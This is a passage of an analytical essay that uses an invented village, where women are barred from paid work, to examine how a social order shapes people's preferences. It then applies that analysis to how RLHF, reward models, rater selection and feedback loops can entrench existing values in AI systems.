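Even perfectly laundered preferences cover only what people were asked about. Kreitner illustrates this with employment law. Workers have considered preferences about pay, benefits and leisure, and economists can study how workers trade these off. But this framework leaves out the system of wage labour, which influences what people can plan to do with their lives. Similarly, a planner under S might ask women whether they would rather have a better well or a new road, carefully correct their answers, and never ask about the bar on paid work.

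### Deliberation

A planner can also bring people together to reflect on their preferences instead of estimating what they would think if they did. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster contrasted politics as a market, which only combines the preferences people arrive with, with politics as a forum, where people discuss what to do and may change their minds. He thought it was a mistake to treat citizens like shoppers, because a shopper chooses mostly for herself while a citizen's choice affects everybody.

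Public debate also requires people to give reasons that others might accept. A man can hardly defend the bar by saying it gets his dinner cooked, so he has to say it benefits the village. Elster thought that people who keep appealing to the common good may eventually come to care about it, even if they were insincere at first.

Sunstein also objected to taking preferences as given because the law influences them, so a government that follows them is partly following its own earlier decisions. People may also express different preferences as consumers and as citizens. Someone may not bother to recycle, because one household makes no difference, but vote for a law requiring everyone to recycle.

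Sunstein says that one possible origin of environmental law is public deliberation, in which new information and perspectives change what citizens and their representatives want. But he admits that this is hard to distinguish from a process in which well-organised groups obtain laws that benefit themselves.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to measure how discussion changes opinion. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a few days, and survey them again. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, and ask experts questions.

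In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions without attending. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats who attended, support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from about 83 to 59 per cent. Views in the control group changed much less.

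The control group makes it likely that the weekend caused these changes, but it does not show how much came from the discussions, since the participants also read the papers and heard the experts. The changes did not consistently favour either the existing order or reform. Republicans became less hostile to immigrants, while Democrats became less keen on a large change in wages.

Quite small changes of this kind would reverse the result in the village. If discussion raised the women's average answer from 1 to 1.2 and reduced the men's objection from 2 to 1.7, R would win by 72 to 68. If it instead persuaded the women that they had been complaining too much, S's lead would grow.

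In 1998 Adam Przeworski, another political scientist, gave a reason to fear the second outcome. He thought most political discussion is about means, such as what a policy will cause, and that most people cannot check what they hear. People with more money can also make themselves heard more often. If employers convince workers that higher wages would destroy their jobs, the workers may oppose higher wages even though they want money as much as ever. Deliberation has then shifted their policy preferences in favour of the people who already dominate the debate.

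In the village, an elder could claim that children suffer when their mothers work. A visitor from R could contradict him from experience, but nobody who has lived only under S could. Whoever invites the speakers and writes the briefing papers therefore has considerable power. Women may also falsify their preferences in front of their husbands. Private questionnaires at the end of the meeting reduce this problem, but they don't help during the discussion, when women most need to hear what the other women think.

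Elster worried about conformity too. He wrote that he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous.

### Capabilities

If the planner adopted Sen's standard and looked at people's capabilities, she would need to know whether the village women can get enough food, see a doctor, travel and earn money, but not how strongly they want to do these things. S would therefore gain nothing by weakening their desires.

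Sen did not draw up a fixed list of capabilities. He wanted public discussion to decide which ones matter in a given society and how much, which means that his approach inherits some of the problems of deliberation. Nussbaum does have a list, with ten entries:

1. Life
2. Bodily health
3. Bodily integrity
4. Senses, imagination and thought
5. Emotions
6. Practical reason
7. Affiliation
8. Living with concern for other species
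9. Play
10. Control over one's political and material environment

The last entry includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. S therefore fails Nussbaum's test, even if every villager prefers it. She intends the list as a basis for constitutional guarantees and wants governments to bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each capability.

Many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves, as Nussbaum accepts, so critics accuse her of paternalism. Part of her reply is that the political goal is for people to have these capabilities, whether or not they use them. The planner must make sure that a woman can take a job, but she may stay at home if she prefers.

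This should reassure a woman who fears that the planner will send her out to work, but it is less helpful to a woman who would prefer the option not to exist. Her husband cannot tell her to go and earn money under S, but he can under R, and she may then lose her quiet life. Nussbaum could answer that practical reason and bodily integrity include the power to refuse him, but the planner would then have to change relations inside the household as well as the law.

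Nussbaum also says that her idea of choice is normative and emphasises critical reasoning that many people do not use. This creates a difficulty for her reply if the village removes the bar and most women stay at home out of habit. If the planner accepts this as their choice, S still influences their lives after its law has gone. If the planner insists that they first think critically about it, she has to judge how they reason and is again open to the charge of paternalism.

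Nussbaum defends the list mainly by philosophical argument, but she also expects it to agree in many respects with what people would want if they were informed. Such agreement would be some evidence that the list does not merely express her own upbringing. But she recognises that power and fear can prevent people from agreeing. If the women under S reject an entry on the list, Nussbaum can say that S has distorted their desires, while her critics can say that the entry is wrong.

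A constitution based on the list gives power to the people who write and interpret it. They can protect a minority, such as the 60 women here, when the total goes against them. But the list gives them little guidance when two social orders fail on different entries. If R let women work but had no clean water, and S had clean water but still barred women from working, both would fail and the list would not rank them.

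### Opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden judges policies by the opportunity they give people, rather than by consistent preferences or a philosopher's list of what is good for them. In Fumagalli's account, Sugden considers a person well off if she can choose whatever she might desire and be willing to pay for. One policy gives her more opportunity than another if it offers everything the other does and something else she might conceivably want.

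The bar already reduces the opportunities of a woman who has no interest in a job today, because she might want one next year. Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, find a related idea in the economists Frank Knight and James Buchanan, who rejected settled preferences as a basis for judging welfare. Knight and Buchanan thought the only stable thing about people's preferences was a vague urge to have better ones. In their view, exploring, learning and being inconsistent are part of developing better preferences.

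Sugden's criterion ranks R above S for the women, because S only lets a woman work at home, while R lets her work at home or take a job. This ranking holds whether she answers +1, +4 or −1.

The men's opportunities are harder to compare. Under S, a man can apply for a workshop job without competing with women. Under R, he loses that option but gains others, such as hiring a woman or living on two wages. Neither set of options contains the other, and Sugden does not try to compare such sets. Since R expands the women's opportunities but does not clearly expand the men's, the criterion does not rank the two orders for the village as a whole.

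If the planner measured opportunity by counting options, ten kinds of spinning would count as more opportunity than a choice between spinning and teaching. To avoid this, she has to know how different the options are, which Fumagalli argues is hard to measure without knowing what people prefer. Women who grew up under S might say that all jobs look much the same, and the planner's measure would then depend on the preferences she was trying to avoid.

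Sugden also considers interactive opportunities, meaning what people can achieve by trading with one another. These opportunities give a stronger objection to S. If a woman would like to work in a workshop and its owner would like to hire her, the bar prevents a deal that both want.

However, Sugden defines a person's opportunities by what she can do with the things she is entitled to. If a woman is entitled to her own labour, the bar stops her from selling it, but if the law of S gives her husband the right to her labour, she has none of her own to sell. The planner cannot use the criterion to decide who should have that right.

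Sugden's approach limits the planner's power over people's choices, but it also leaves the distribution of property as it is. A man with land and savings can do far more under R than a woman with neither, even if the law treats them alike. The planner could first redistribute property according to some theory of fairness, but she would need to find that theory elsewhere.

Sugden's view of responsibility also makes it harder to object to the effects of upbringing. He pictures a person who identifies with all her actions, past, present and future. If a woman stays at home after the bar is lifted, she seems to have no grounds for complaint, even if she stays because S taught her to.

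### Asking people who have lived under both orders

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill suggested that the way to compare two pleasures is to ask people who have experienced both. A planner could likewise look for women who have lived under both S and R. She would have to find enough of them and learn which they had lived under first.

The invented answers below show why the sequence matters. The men answer −2 as before.

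| Women the planner asks | Average answer | R's lead if all 60 women answered this way |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up under S, now live under R | +3 | +100 |
| Grew up under R, now live under S | +1.2 | −8 |

Both groups know what each order is like, but the women in each judge the other order by their current tastes. A woman who has lived under R for ten years may have friends at work and skills she enjoys using, so she imagines S as a life without them. A woman who has moved to S may have made friends at home and found other things to do. If both groups favoured the same order, the planner would have good evidence for it, but when they disagree, the planner can get either result by choosing which group to ask.

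The two groups may also be unusual, since women who leave S for R probably disliked S more than their neighbours did. The planner would learn more from people who changed orders for reasons beyond their control, as the East Germans did when their country reunited with the West. But even the East Germans kept some preferences from the order they grew up in, so the most recent order is not the only influence.

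Voorhoeve shows that the difficulty can arise even when nobody has suffered oppression or lacks information. In one example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, which would make him a successful banker and give him a banker's tastes. He rates lives from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Life | Paul's rating as an artist | Paul's rating as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | not given |
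| Successful banker with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

If a planner judges each life by the tastes Paul would have while living it, banking scores 1 and art 0.8, but this method ignores his present wish to remain someone who loves art. If she judges by his present tastes, art scores 0.8 and banking 0.3, but she disregards the opinion of the man who would live the banker's life. Asking Paul after he has tried both careers does not solve the problem, because he would compare them as a banker.

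A temporary reform can reduce the influence of the most recent social order on people's preferences. In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the inner city. The charge ended in July, and the city's residents voted on it in September, after several weeks without it. About a third of residents had supported the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority voted to bring it back. Support rose to about two-thirds after the charge became permanent in 2007.

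The voters were living without the charge when they voted, so they were not simply defending what they had at the time. Many had probably noticed that traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial. Experience did not persuade everyone. Several neighbouring municipalities, whose residents had to pay to drive into the city, held their own votes, and most people who voted there opposed the charge.

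People can find out in a few months what a city is like with less traffic, but a trial that short can't reveal what women would want if they had grown up expecting to work. Somebody also has to start the trial before most people support it, which gives that person the power to overrule the majority for a while. In the village, a trial long enough to be informative could be hard to distinguish from adopting R.

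### Choosing between the remedies

Voorhoeve thinks problems like Paul's are a reason to measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different ideas of a good life can all recognise as valuable. In the village, such a list could probably include health, but the villagers disagree about whether it should include a job.

Kreitner suggests using several theories of welfare and giving each more weight where it works best. A planner could use capabilities to decide whether women may work and preferences to decide when the workshops should open. She would still have to justify which questions she assigned to each theory, and a defender of S would assign them differently.

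| Remedy | What the planner must know | Result in the village | How the existing order can still affect the result | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude antisocial preferences | People's motives | R, if malice explains more than a quarter of the men's objection | Men may object without malice, and women's resentment does not count | Whoever judges motives |
| Use informed preferences | What people would want if they knew more | R, if information raises the women's average above 1.33 | Tastes from childhood can survive full information | Experts who estimate these preferences |
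| Remove the bias towards what is likely | What people would want if they did not know which order they had | Uncertain | People keep the tastes that the order gave them | Whoever decides what people should ignore |
| Deliberate | What people want after discussion | Either | Dominant groups may persuade the others | Whoever sets the agenda and chooses the speakers |
| Judge by capabilities | What people can do and be | R, on Nussbaum's list | Women may not use their new options, and the list's author has an upbringing too | Whoever writes and interprets the list |
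| Judge by opportunity | Which options people have and who owns what | R for the women, no ranking for the village | The criterion starts from existing entitlements | People who already own property |
| Ask people who have lived under both | Their answers and the sequence in which they lived under each order | Depends on whom she asks | Their most recent order influences their answers | Whoever chooses the witnesses or starts a trial |

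## Expressed preferences as the target of AI training

AI developers face a problem much like the village planner's. They want a system to give good answers but cannot write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, so many ask people to compare answers and train the system on the results. If those people grew up under order S, the system may pick up what that upbringing led them to find acceptable.

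### From comparisons to a training goal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. People called raters see two outputs from the AI system and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every output a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. Developers train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

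The standard formula linking scores to choices is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to apply for a job that her husband doesn't want her to take. Output A helps her apply, and output B advises her to stay at home. If 69 of 100 raters choose A, the reward model will score A about 0.8 higher than B, because 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is about 0.69. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would fit the raters' choices as well as 5.8 and 5.0.

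A system trained only to earn a high score would always give answer A. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from how the system behaved before this training. Suppose the system was equally likely to give either answer at first, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. It then does best by giving A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(0.8/0.2)), or about 98 per cent. Training has turned a 69 per cent majority among raters into near-unanimity in the system's answers. If 69 raters had chosen B, the system would almost always have told the woman to stay at home.

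Raters in this example say which output they prefer but not how strongly, so the method works like the majority vote that R would win in the village. If the 60 women choose A and the 40 men choose B, A gets the higher score.

Upbringing can still affect the result when there are more than two possible outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling many raters' comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose the system could also tell the woman to ask her husband. The women rank "apply" first, then "ask your husband", then "stay at home", while the men rank "ask your husband" first, then "stay at home", then "apply".

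| Output | Points from 60 women | Points from 40 men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apply" | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| "Ask your husband" | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| "Stay at home" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

"Ask your husband" gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 villagers prefer "apply". If the villagers compare every pair equally often, the reward model will predict that 58 per cent of them prefer "ask your husband" to "apply", when only 40 per cent do. The prediction is wrong because three scores cannot match all three sets of choices. If the women had put "ask your husband" last, "apply" would have scored highest. S could therefore influence the system by teaching women that asking permission is reasonable, without changing anyone's first choice.

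### What raters judge and what developers write

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters whether an output meets some standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what the raters would want for themselves. They argue that developers who describe this as learning human preferences are really teaching the system to meet those standards.

This limits how much raters' own tastes can affect the system, but raters still have to interpret the standard. A rater who grew up under S may sincerely think output A is harmful because it could break up a marriage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice some kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

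Developers also rely on principles that they write themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, so developers need fewer human judgements of individual answers. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) gives further examples in which written rules supply part of the reward, including DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used such rules to train it to reason.

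Rodemann and colleagues favour this approach because they think people are better at stating sensible principles than at following them. But someone still has to apply a principle to each case. If a developer writes "be helpful", the system may help the woman apply or help her keep the peace at home, depending partly on the text and comparisons in its earlier training.

### Where the existing order enters and where developers override it

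Rating is paid work, so if a developer hired raters in the village under S, only the 40 men could legally take the job, and all of them would rate "stay at home" above "apply". The social order would determine whose preferences the developer collected, even before upbringing affected the answers.

Real developers are not restricted in this way, but they rarely have a random sample of the public either. Rodemann and colleagues note that raters usually select themselves, and people who decline to take part often differ systematically from those who agree. Collecting more comparisons from the same kinds of people doesn't solve this problem, because it still leaves out everyone else.

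The existing social order can also influence a model through its training text, before anyone rates its outputs. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents than others, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly in descriptions by outsiders. A model trained on the village archive under S might learn more about what the elders thought women wanted than about what the women themselves wanted.

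Preference data can also become outdated. Suppose 55 per cent of raters preferred B when a developer collected the comparisons, but 55 per cent prefer A ten years later. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons would still score B higher. The developer could correct this by collecting new comparisons, so old data delays a change in the system's answers but does not prevent it.

Developers can also override the existing order, deliberately or by accident. A company based in a society like R might write a principle that men and women should have the same opportunities, and apply it to users in S. Another company might hire all its raters in R and never learn what people in S think. The second company would still train its system on expressed preferences, but not on preferences shaped by S.

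### Whose opinions the models express

Researchers have begun to measure whose opinions these methods favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew surveys of the American public. Some models' scores matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the models tended to match the same demographic groups better than the rest. A developer who switched reward models might therefore get closer to public opinion overall and still favour the same groups.

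Stereotypes follow a less regular pattern. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) turned existing tests of social bias into pairs of outputs and checked which output each reward model preferred. Of the five models it examined in depth, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another, and the models did not all lean in the same direction. A high score on the usual benchmarks for reward models did not guarantee less bias.

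*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used answers from the Pew surveys to train experimental models on controlled mixtures of opinion. Training could amplify an imbalance of opinion in the data, much as 69 per cent became 98 per cent in the example above. Some sequences of training also made a value preference hard to remove later. A second model could acquire the preference even when it learned only how to perform tasks from the first. The old preference might therefore persist after a developer replaced biased comparisons with better ones.

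These results concern reward models and experimental models, so they do not establish how far the chat systems people use today differ from the public. Surveying those systems directly also has problems. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues of the survey methods researchers use to compare models with human cultures. The study found that a model's answers could change with the format of the question, and that its agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. A single survey might therefore make a model look closer to some population than it is.

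If better measurements found that chat systems differ systematically from the public, the simple claim that preference training preserves public opinion would be false. For example, 60 per cent of a country might think men should have priority when jobs are scarce, while the leading systems almost always reject this view. The systems would then not be reproducing what most people there had learned to prefer.

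But they might still favour another part of the existing order. A system that agreed most with educated, well-paid people could oppose the majority on women's work and side with the rich on taxes. Neuman suggests that models' constant appeals to rights, tolerance and inclusion may echo the professional norms of universities and technology companies. Those values may be right, but they also come from powerful institutions. To find out whether training is conservative, researchers would have to compare a system's answers with public opinion on each issue and ask who gains from each difference.

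Neuman proposes a way to find out where such values come from. Researchers could ask a model about invented groups with different incomes and risks, then give the same groups familiar names and see whether its judgements change. They could also test the model before and after the training that uses raters and written principles. If its answers defend the worst-off group only after that training, the developer's choices are a more likely source than the pretraining text.

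### Raters who change their answers

A reward model treats a rater's choice as a sign of a stable preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and the life years they would gain. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

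Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when they had to weigh several advantages against each other. Participants who took more features into account changed their answers more often.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median, first by how consistently each person answered the repeated comparisons and then by how far models fitted to that person's separate sessions agreed. On both measures, 153 people were in the less stable half and 147 in the more stable half. A median split puts about half the participants in the less stable group however consistent they all are, so 153 is not the number of people who changed their moral views, which the study did not count.

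The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, using the same kind of formula as a reward model. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. They also fitted models to answers from one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153, errors increased over time with models fitted to the first, third or fourth session. With models fitted to the second session, the increase was just short of statistical significance.

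Training a single older language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's pooled answers reduced the gap between the two groups to 5 percentage points. However, the model made more errors for every group than the individual models did.

These changes could have several causes. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but could not tell which it was from the choices alone, just as a researcher could not tell the fox from the injured violinist with a survey.

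Two weeks is too short to see how a society's values change, and people who answer at random do not necessarily favour the existing order. Suppose each rater in the first example has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake. Support for A falls from 69 to about 65 per cent, and the gap in scores falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, but A still scores higher. Inconsistent answers help preserve the existing order only if the errors tend in one direction, for example if tired raters tend to choose the more familiar answer.

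### Norms, floors and thicker values

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel made an early case against using preferences alone to guide AI. Drawing on Sen's work on deprived people, he argued that a system following preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. He preferred to align AI with moral principles. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he thought the main task was to find a fair way to choose those principles rather than to discover the one true theory.

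Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such principles hard to put into practice, so they propose the narrower goal of aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those norms. In their view, a good general assistant respects a person's values, admits when it is unsure what she wants, does not manipulate her, and helps her make an informed choice. It might also refuse to harm others on her behalf.

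These norms would help the woman who asked about a job. An assistant that followed them would tell her what the job involved, including the risks, and leave the decision to her. It would not need to know whether S had weakened her ambition.

But social roles are part of the existing order. The villagers under S might agree that a good assistant supports a wife in her duties, just as they agree on what makes a good wife. Requiring everyone to accept the norms does not remove this risk, because the men could reject any norm that helped women find work. If nothing could change without the men's consent, the requirement would protect S just as a rule permitting only Pareto improvements would. The women could also reject the old norms, so the outcome would depend on which norms applied until everyone agreed.

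Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow some judgements to count more than others. They suggest that developers might select raters from the groups that an output could harm, or give the most weight to the person who objects most strongly. These methods could help the village women if the developer recognised them as the people at risk, but the men might reply that a change in family life harms them too.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) make the entrenchment argument more directly in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They think values and institutions support each other. In a corrupt country, for example, people may learn to favour relatives and pay bribes because honest behaviour doesn't work, and those habits then keep the country corrupt. An AI system that follows local preferences would make these habits easier to practise and justify. They argue that representing every group's views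 wouldn't solve this, because a system that reproduced each group's typical view of gender roles would just offer a choice of biases.

As evidence, they cite the World Values Survey, in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. This is weak evidence about preferences, because someone who says connections are common may hate having to use them. Baber would describe using them as the best of bad options. The survey's answers on bribery are more relevant, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable.

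Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They call this a floor. Systems could still adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give family or individual ambition. Competence would mean achieving the user's goal rather than winning her approval, because raters tend to reward answers that agree with them.

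In the village, accuracy would be useful, because the system could tell people whether the evidence supports the elder's claim about the children of working mothers. The rule of law helps less, because the bar on women's work is itself a law. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean predictable rules that officials apply uniformly, not obedience to every statute, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. But officials could apply the bar predictably to every woman without exception. Kazeev and Phan also say that their floor should prevent AI from endorsing caste segregation, yet a system could describe such segregation accurately, be honest about supporting it, and break no law. Ruling out that endorsement seems to require something beyond the four commitments.

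Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticize the way developers represent values. A list of preferences records that someone put her career before her relationships, but not whether she chose this from ambition or under pressure. It would also record the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as a shift in taste, with no sign that the later view was better. Written principles at least let people say what they care about, but Edelman and colleagues think such principles are vulnerable to slogans, lobbying and capture by people with cultural or political power.

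Their alternative is to use "thick" models of value, which also represent why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. In one existing method, an interviewer presents people with a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on some of these considerations, whereas a preference survey asking which outcome they favour might only divide them into two camps.

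Edelman and colleagues also want to apply such models to companies, markets and governments. They argue that a system that serves its operator perfectly can still do harm if the operator's goals are bad. They concede that the work is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

A thick model could separate an elder's slogan about family values from what he cares about, but it would not necessarily remove what he learned under S. He might say that he attends to modesty and devotion, that these are part of living well, and that he has thought about them all his life. To reject his answer, a developer would need a view about which values are better. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value can improve on another by correcting something it overlooked. This standard might favour a woman who says that devotion should be voluntary, but the elder could claim that she has overlooked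 her children's needs.

### Who chooses the standard

A natural objection to all four proposals is that they shift power from the people whose preferences developers collect to whoever chooses the standard. A company in R that tells its system to treat men and women as equals overrules most of the men in S, who had no say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that an attempt to build one powerful system for all humanity would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values".

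Asking the public to help write the rules does not fully answer the reply. Li points out that public participation depends on a society's institutions, and could increase existing inequalities where those institutions are weak. In the village, the men already have a council, but the women would have to organise one first. Leaving people out also has drawbacks, however. Li describes research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

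Kazeev and Phan answer that training on preferences is less democratic than it sounds. In practice, it follows the preferences of whichever raters a company could afford to hire. Someone also chooses the questions, the outputs to compare and the rule for combining the answers. Even correcting an unrepresentative sample requires a view about whose preferences should count for more, and Neuman calls such reweighting "an act of political philosophy". Developers who train only on preferences therefore exercise the same kind of power.

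However, they exercise it less visibly. A villager can read a principle that says wives should ask their husbands before taking a job, and object to it. She could hardly discover from a reward model's scores that this advice had won because so many women ranked it second. But a company can rewrite a principle in an afternoon and change what its system tells everyone, while shifting the judgements of thousands of independent raters takes longer.

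Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons for it, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This would let the villagers object to the floor but not decide what it should be. If the women complained that the system was too timid and the men complained that it was too bold, the developer would still have to decide who was right.

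## How AI systems and their users' values feed back on each other

So far, the village's raters have formed their preferences before the AI system gave anyone advice. Once people use the system, its answers may change what they want, and the developer's next set of comparisons will reflect that change.

"Ask your husband" got the highest score in the village. The reward model predicted that 58 per cent of villagers preferred it to "apply", but only 40 per cent did. Suppose the system gives this advice for a year, and 18 of the 60 women come to think it is the best of the three answers. The prediction would then be correct, because those 18 women and the 40 men make up 58 per cent of the village.

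| Output | Points at first | Points a year later |
|---|---|---|
| "Apply" | 120 | 102 |
| "Ask your husband" | 140 | 158 |
| "Stay at home" | 40 | 40 |

A developer who collects new comparisons will see the lead over "apply" grow from 20 points to 56. She may conclude that the first round of training matched what people already wanted, although the training partly created that preference.

Parents and schools also pass on values that later support parents and schools in turn, but this takes a generation. A developer can retrain an AI system every few months, and the system can give the same advice in every household. This loop does not favour S in particular, since it could have strengthened "apply" if "apply" had won the first round.

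### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such loops could produce lock-in, a state in which a set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to change. Its mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In the village, this might be how often children fall ill when their mothers work. Each person keeps making her own measurements, which contain random errors. She also consults the AI, which combines what everyone has told it.

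People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. If Ann tells Ben that the well is dry, and Ben later repeats this to her, she has learned nothing new. But if she doesn't realise that Ben heard it from her, she will become more confident and tell him so, and he will repeat it with more conviction.

The weight the AI gives each person's belief (λ₁) and the weight each person gives the AI's estimate (λ₂) determine how far this goes. A weight of 1 counts the other's evidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it.

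If N is 101, the AI has 100 users. Suppose each user starts with one unit of evidence and both weights are 0.1. The AI collects 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each user takes 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit back from it. The old evidence has returned at full strength, and will do so again on every later trip. Small changes in the weights make a large difference:

| Both weights | Units the AI collects | Units each user takes back | Units each user takes back after ten trips |
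|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

In general, each unit of evidence returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this figure is greater than 1, old evidence multiplies on every trip, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate. Users become more and more certain of an estimate that depends mostly on their earliest measurements, errors included. Qiu and colleagues prove that users then never settle on the true value, but that they do if the figure is below 1. With 100 users, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

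This condition seems easy to meet, since it lets people and the AI ignore almost nine-tenths of what they hear from each other. With millions of users, it would be even easier to meet if the weights stayed the same. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave each of its 100 users a weight of only 1/100, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. An AI can also learn from sources other than its users, and people can check its facts. Nobody yet knows how much these factors weaken the loop.

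The proof shows that the final estimate will be wrong, but not by how much. The error comes from chance in the early measurements, so it does not favour either social order.

The model also requires a fact that people can be wrong about. It could describe the villagers' beliefs about children's health, and a false belief might explain part of the men's objection to R. But it has no true value for how strongly a woman ought to want a job, so it cannot show that +1 is a mistake and +4 is not.

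### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority described to them as an expert. The authority was the same model, and it only combined the agents' own opinions.

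Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

The agents lost their original mixture of views, and some switched sides, which we would not expect if the loop simply preserved existing opinion. A similar loop in a society might replace the prevailing view with another and then make the new view hard to change. However, all the agents and the authority used the same language model, so the direction they moved in may reflect that model's tendencies. Real people also have experiences that an AI has not summarised for them.

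To look for this feedback loop among real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The measure ranges from 0, when all the concepts are the same, to 1, when they are all unrelated.

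If the feedback loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever the website switches to a new model version, assuming OpenAI trained that version on more recent human data.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity on moral, political and religious concepts over the year | Fell | Rose |
| Diversity on all concepts over the year | Fell | Fell |
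| Trend on moral, political and religious concepts after a new version | Turned downward | Turned downward after both updates, but other measures gave mixed results for the second |

The rise in diversity with GPT-3.5 Turbo counts against a general loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use the models for more purposes, which would counteract the loop. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for differences between them. All six measures of diversity declined after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

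Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they do not know what caused the drops. The measure also records what people write about, not what they conclude. If everyone in the village started asking about women's work and stopped asking about religion, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed more than ever. To test the cause, Qiu and colleagues propose an experiment with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for a random group of users.

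### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant could affect its user's values in another way, by treating her as the person she used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model a society in which everyone has an assistant. Two equations describe each user and her assistant:

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

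rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the values that would best suit her present circumstances. Experience moves V towards E at rate w. The assistant acts on M, which pulls V towards M with strength α. The assistant updates M at rate λ, so M is always somewhat out of date while V is changing.

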